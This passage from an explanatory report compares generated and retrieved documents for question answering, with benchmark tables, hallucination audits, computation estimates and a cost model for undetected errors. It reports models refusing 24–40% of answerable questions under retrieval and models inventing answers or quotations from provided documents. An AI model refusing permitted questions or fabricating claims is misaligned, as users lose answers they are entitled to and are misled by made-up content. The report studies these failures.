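| Wikipedia passages from DPR | 66.3 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| Google search | 70.1 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
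| GenRead | 71.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |

They attribute the loss on Natural Questions mainly to questions whose answers change over time. They cite an earlier estimate that such questions make up about 16.5% of the set. For example, the answer to "Who won the MVP for the National League?" was Giancarlo Stanton for 2017 and Christian Yelich for 2018.

The answer key for these questions reflects Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, so an up-to-date answer can be marked wrong. DPR searched that same edition, and the scores don't show that retrieved text did better because it was fresher. Yu and colleagues cite another group that switched to the December 2021 edition and lost 4.4 points, a drop nearly as large as GenRead's deficit. Google search, which could find newer pages, scored slightly below GenRead.

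Liao and colleagues tested their 2024 system with different documents. These are exact-match scores for the version with a 770-million-weight reader:

| Documents | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by their small T5 | 65.5 | 45.3 | 42.3 |
| Ten, retrieved | 69.7 | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| Ten, generated | 70.9 | 54.5 | 48.8 |

The single generated document scores 4 to 8 points lower than the ten retrieved passages, or 2 to 4 points lower with a 3-billion-weight reader. Liao and colleagues state that one short document matches or exceeds retrieval methods that use ten. This is true on TriviaQA, where the single document scores 65.5% and the standard reader of the same size with ten retrieved passages scores 61.9%, but the single document scores lower on the other two sets.

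The single document does save computing time. In a smaller version of the system, the reader processed 522 tokens per question instead of 1,748 and finished the test in less than a third of the time. The system loses some accuracy in exchange, which may be a sensible trade on a cheap device.

In comparisons published in 2026, models answered questions about as accurately with generated documents as with retrieved passages. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Align Documents to Questions*, had Llama-3-8B answer four sets of questions. It got 40.6% right on average with five retrieved passages and 40.3% with generated documents. Retrieved passages gave better results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and generated documents gave better results on the other two sets, whose questions require combining facts. Mistral-7B averaged 40.8% with retrieved passages and 40.9% with generated documents.

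Du and colleagues found a different pattern with a similar model. Generated documents scored higher than retrieval on TriviaQA (67.5% to 62.2%) and Natural Questions (50.3% to 48.6%), but lower on WebQuestions (41.6% to 48.3%). GenRead's results on Natural Questions and WebQuestions were the reverse. With differences this small, the choice of retriever, prompt and scoring rule can easily determine which method scores higher.

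Both comparisons use small models from 2024 to write the documents. A current frontier model would probably write better ones, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. But we can't infer from Llama's results how much better they would be, or whether the gain would hold for subjects that Wikipedia barely covers.

Models that answer from memory do much worse on questions that require precise chains of facts. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on three sets of questions about Wikidata and scored the overlap between their answers and the accepted ones. DeepSeek-V3, reasoning from memory and voting over several attempts, scored 49.7%, 26.3% and 33.6%. A model with only 4 billion weights, trained to look up triples in Wikidata, scored 66.4%, 47.8% and 48.7%. DeepSeek-V3 did not write a background document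 before answering, so this does not directly test generate-then-read, but such a document would have to add 15 to 22 points to close the gap.

### Few errors, and harmless ones

The 4% figure from the audit by Liao and colleagues is weak evidence that errors are few, because the sample was small and the judges probably counted only obvious falsehoods.

Li and colleagues report a much higher figure. They split generated documents into single facts, had GPT-4o compare each fact with the five retrieved passages, and found 33.7% unsupported. They call this hallucination, but many of these facts may be true and just missing from the passages. The share of false facts is probably well below a third, but the 4% could still be a large underestimate.

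When a generated document gets the requested fact wrong, the error often ends up in the answer, even if a correct retrieved passage is provided alongside it. Such errors are most common on the questions for which a user most needs outside help.

### What else retrieval supplies

A model can't recall an event that happened after its training. Yu and colleagues list this as a limit of GenRead, because adding new knowledge would probably require retraining the model, whereas a retrieval system only needs new documents.

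Generated documents can't replace retrieved ones when the answer is in private material, such as a hospital's patient records or a company's contracts. A public model can't recall this material, so the chance that a document it generates contains the answer is close to zero. Public but obscure facts pose a milder version of the same problem.

Sun and colleagues distinguish a correct answer from a supported one, which can be derived from the retrieved facts. A document that a model writes from memory can lead to a correct answer but can't support it in this sense. If the document says that Robert Sean Leonard played the judge in *Good Will Hunting*, the user has no cast list to check this against. The model could add references, but it might invent those too, so checking them would require retrieval.

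Retrieval doesn't guarantee full support either. Sun and colleagues trained an agent to collect evidence, and its evidence coverage was 78% on one set of questions and 59% on another. When they trained it without a reward for finding evidence, coverage dropped by 5 to 7 points but answer scores fell by less than 3, so scoring only the answers would miss most of the drop in coverage.

A retrieved passage can contradict a misconception that the model would repeat in its own document, because the passage's mistakes are independent of the model's. This advantage shrinks as similar models write more of the web.

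Retrieval also takes less computation per question once the system is running. Yu and colleagues estimated how many basic arithmetic operations each method needs. The one-time conversion of all of Wikipedia into searchable form takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. After that, a search takes 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per question, while having InstructGPT write ten short documents takes 9.6 × 10¹³, or 3,000 times as many. From these rounded figures, generation uses less computation in total only for the first 2,400 questions or so (the paper gives 2,473). The estimate leaves out the work of keeping the collection up to date.

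### Retrieval fails too

A fair comparison between generated and retrieved documents has to account for retrieval's errors. DPR's first 20 passages lack the answer to a fifth of the questions in Natural Questions, even though one fact is enough to answer them. A poor passage can also make a model less accurate than having no passage. InstructGPT answered 57.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly without any document, but 53.8% when Yu and colleagues gave it a passage from DPR.

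The problem is much worse when an answer needs several facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. With ten passages, their retriever found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. They then tested three models on 50 of these questions:

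| Model | Ten passages retrieved from 609 articles | All the needed articles, plus 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

These models answered well when they had the right articles, so most of the loss in accuracy comes from the search. GPT-5 was also right far more often than the retriever found every needed fact, so some of its correct answers probably lacked full support, and a user who followed the citations could not have confirmed them.

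In a related test on research papers, the models refused to answer 24–40% of answerable questions when they relied on retrieval, compared with 13–18% when they were given all the papers. An unnecessary refusal is annoying, but the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

Models also invent answers when they are given documents to answer from. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents that a program had filled with made-up facts, so the models could not answer from memory. Some questions asked about people or details that appear nowhere in the documents. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other top models did so for 5–7%. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested made up answers to more than 10%.

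Those rates apply only to the trick questions. In ordinary use, the damage depends on how often people ask about things their documents don't cover.

Roig also found that models that are good at finding facts can still invent them. With 32,000 tokens of context, Qwen3-235B answered about 89% of all questions correctly but made up answers to more than a fifth of the trick questions. GLM 4.5 answered 97% correctly and made up answers to fewer than 2% of the trick questions. Most models made up fewer answers at higher temperatures, contrary to the usual advice to set the temperature to zero for factual work. Endless responses were up to 48 times as common at a temperature of 0 as at 1.

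*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three products in a more realistic setting. Each product was given up to 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, then asked questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained hallucinations. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents.

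Most of these errors were ones such as stating a senator's opinion as fact or describing an article's intended audience without any basis in the text, rather than inventing names or numbers. A few were more serious, including fabricated quotations and a claim, absent from the cited document, that the ban was a response to Chinese policy.

The sample is small, and only one person labelled the responses. Twelve of the 40 responses were faulty, which gives a 95% interval of 18% to 45% for the error rate. The paper also appears to swap two counts. It reports errors in four of ten responses for Gemini and six of 15 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the product with ten responses. If errors were equally common in all three products, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time, so its lower error rate is suggestive but could be due to chance.

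These failures weaken the case for retrieval, but generated documents still can't replace it. A reporter can open the hearing transcript and see that a claim was only a senator's opinion. If a search misses passages, a developer can improve it or retrieve more passages. When a model writes the document from memory, the user has no source to check, and the developer can add a missing fact only by training the model on new text or giving it new text to read.

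### Uses between the two

Many systems use generated text without relying on it as evidence. How much falsehood they tolerate depends on whether the text reaches the reader, and on what happens to it first. This table runs from the most tolerant use to the least:

| Use of generated text | Does the reader see it? | What a false statement can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a search agent | Only in training | Teach the agent a bad habit |
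| Searching with it | No | Lead the search to the wrong passages |
| Checking it against retrieved passages | Only if it passes | Slip through the check |
| Rewriting retrieved passages | Yes, instead of the originals | Distort a correct passage |
| Merging it with retrieved passages | Yes, unchecked | Win out over a correct passage |

A search agent that learns by trial and error may need a huge number of searches, and commercial search engines charge for them. *ZeroSearch* (2025) replaces the search engine with a language model during training. The model can write either useful or deliberately misleading documents, and the practice searches get harder as training continues. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on real searches, although running the simulated search engine still requires expensive graphics processors.

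Fan and colleagues had the agent write its own search results during training. It earned rewards for correct final answers and for following the format, and afterwards it could use a real search engine without further training. A false document that leads to a wrong answer earns no reward, which limits the harm from such documents. But this training may also teach an agent that already knows the answer to ignore the documents.

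A generated document can be used to search for real evidence. A short question often shares few words with the passage that answers it. In HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a model writes a document that might answer the question, and a dense retriever looks for real passages that resemble it. The reader model then works from those passages. The false statement about who wrote *As Time Goes By* would hardly matter here, because the document would still resemble real pages about the sitcom. A false answer to the question itself is riskier. For example, a document in which Will Byers dies could lead the retriever to passages about Will instead of passages about Benny.

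In the comparison by Du and colleagues, HyDE scored 72.3% on TriviaQA, 53.4% on Natural Questions and 54.6% on WebQuestions, which is 5 to 10 points higher than plain retrieval and 3 to 13 points higher than generated documents alone. Their system uses five generated documents to choose among passages found by an ordinary retriever. With a keyword retriever on Natural Questions, this raised the share of questions with an answer in the first 20 passages from 62.9% to 75.6%. The system scored highest on all three datasets, but it also gives the generated documents to the model that answers the question and does not try to resolve contradictions, so it is less tolerant of errors than HyDE.

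Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2023), in *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering*, had GPT-3.5 answer 6,980 questions without retrieved text. They then searched a collection of 8 million passages using both the question and the answer, and asked the same model whether the retrieved passage supported the answer. In a second experiment, the model split its answer into single statements, checked each one and corrected it where necessary. The model's verdicts were right more than 80% of the time, but it failed to catch some wrong answers.

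The model that checked the passages also rejected good evidence. Huo and colleagues looked at 100 passages from their best retriever that the model had rejected as not answering the question, and found that 62 did answer it. The model rejected one passage that named the right spreadsheet function because the passage also mentioned other functions.

Suppose that 10% of generated answers are false, and that a check of this quality stops 80% of the false ones and passes 80% of the true ones. Out of 100 answers, 72 true and two false ones pass. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.7%, but the check also rejects 18 true answers. Searching with the answer may also favor passages that resemble a false claim. Searching only for the subject's name, as in the LLMpedia audit, would avoid this.

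Li and colleagues tried to combine the readability of generated text with the facts of retrieved text. They had a larger model rewrite retrieved passages as background documents, then trained a model with 1 billion weights on the rewrites that led to correct answers and stayed close to the originals. In one example, the question is who wrote the lyrics of "Can't Get You Out of My Head", and the rewrite names Cathy Dennis and Rob Davis. A compressed version of the same evidence listed the singer, Kylie Minogue, first among the writers, and the model answering the question picked her.

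Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 45.4% with the rewrites, which took about 0.02 seconds per question to produce. GPT-5 mini also improved on Natural Questions, from 43.8% to 46.6%. Rewriting introduced some errors, as 9.2% of the facts in the rewrites had no support in the original passages. A careful system would keep the originals so that users can check them.

Rewriting the retrieved passage helped most when the passage was correct and competed with a false generated document. On such questions from Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B answered 19.4% correctly with the raw passage and 77.4% with the rewritten one. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the style of the rewrite. Style probably explains part of it, but the rewriter was also given the question and trained on rewrites that had led to the right answer, so stating the answer clearly may have helped just as much.

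Yu and colleagues also gave their trained reader generated and retrieved documents together. Averaged over the three sets, exact match was 5.7 points higher than with retrieved documents alone and 4.4 points higher than with generated documents alone. Each kind of document covered questions that the other missed.

An off-the-shelf reader gains much less from merging generated and retrieved documents. In the tests by Li and colleagues, merging raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 40.6% to 41.8% but lowered its score on Natural Questions from 42.6% to 41.8%. The reader that Yu and colleagues used had been trained on thousands of questions with known answers, and it may have learned when to rely on each kind of document. A reader without that training is exposed to false text in the merged documents and has to detect it on its own.

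### When an error rate is low enough

None of these scores shows whether a system is good enough to use, because that depends on what a mistake costs and on whether anyone catches it. Here is an example with invented figures. Two systems each answer 92% of questions correctly:

- One reads generated documents. Users have no source to check, but an eighth of the wrong answers look odd enough for them to notice. The other 7% of all answers are undetected errors.
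- The other retrieves passages and links to them. Users spend a minute on the source, which costs 40 cents of their time, and catch five out of eight wrong answers. That leaves 3% undetected.

As a third option, an expert can review every answer for $20, which leaves 0.1% undetected. The expected cost of a question is

cost of checking + rate of undetected errors × cost of one undetected error

Suppose an undetected error costs 10 cents in a pub quiz and $5,000 in a question about a drug dose, as an average over many harmless mistakes and a few terrible ones:

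| | Generated documents | Retrieval, with the source checked | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | 7% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Cost per quiz question | $0.007 | $0.403 | $20.00 |
| Cost per dose question | $350.00 | $150.40 | $25.00 |

For the quiz, a 7% error rate costs less than a cent per question, so reducing it is not worth 40 cents. For drug doses, the same error rate costs $350 per question. Retrieval lowers the rate to 3%, which is still far too high when an expert can bring the total cost down to $25.

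The break-even point between two options is the difference in checking costs divided by the difference in undetected errors. Checking a retrieved source pays off when an undetected error costs more than

$0.40 / (0.07 − 0.03) = $10

and expert review beats checking the source when an error costs more than $19.60 / 0.029, or about $676. Generated documents are the best choice below $10, which covers a lot of casual questions.

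The audited rates can't be used directly in this formula, because they don't measure wrong answers, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues measured how many wrong answers a user would notice.

The example also shows why exact match alone can't determine whether generated documents can replace retrieved evidence. The two systems are equally accurate, and retrieval is better at higher stakes only because users can check its sources. Even if the retrieval system answered just 87% of questions correctly, users who caught five out of eight errors would miss errors in 4.9% of answers, compared with 7% for generation, and the break-even point would rise only to about $19. But if users never open the sources and notice only the odd-looking answers, both original systems leave 7% of answers wrong and undetected, and retrieval has no advantage.
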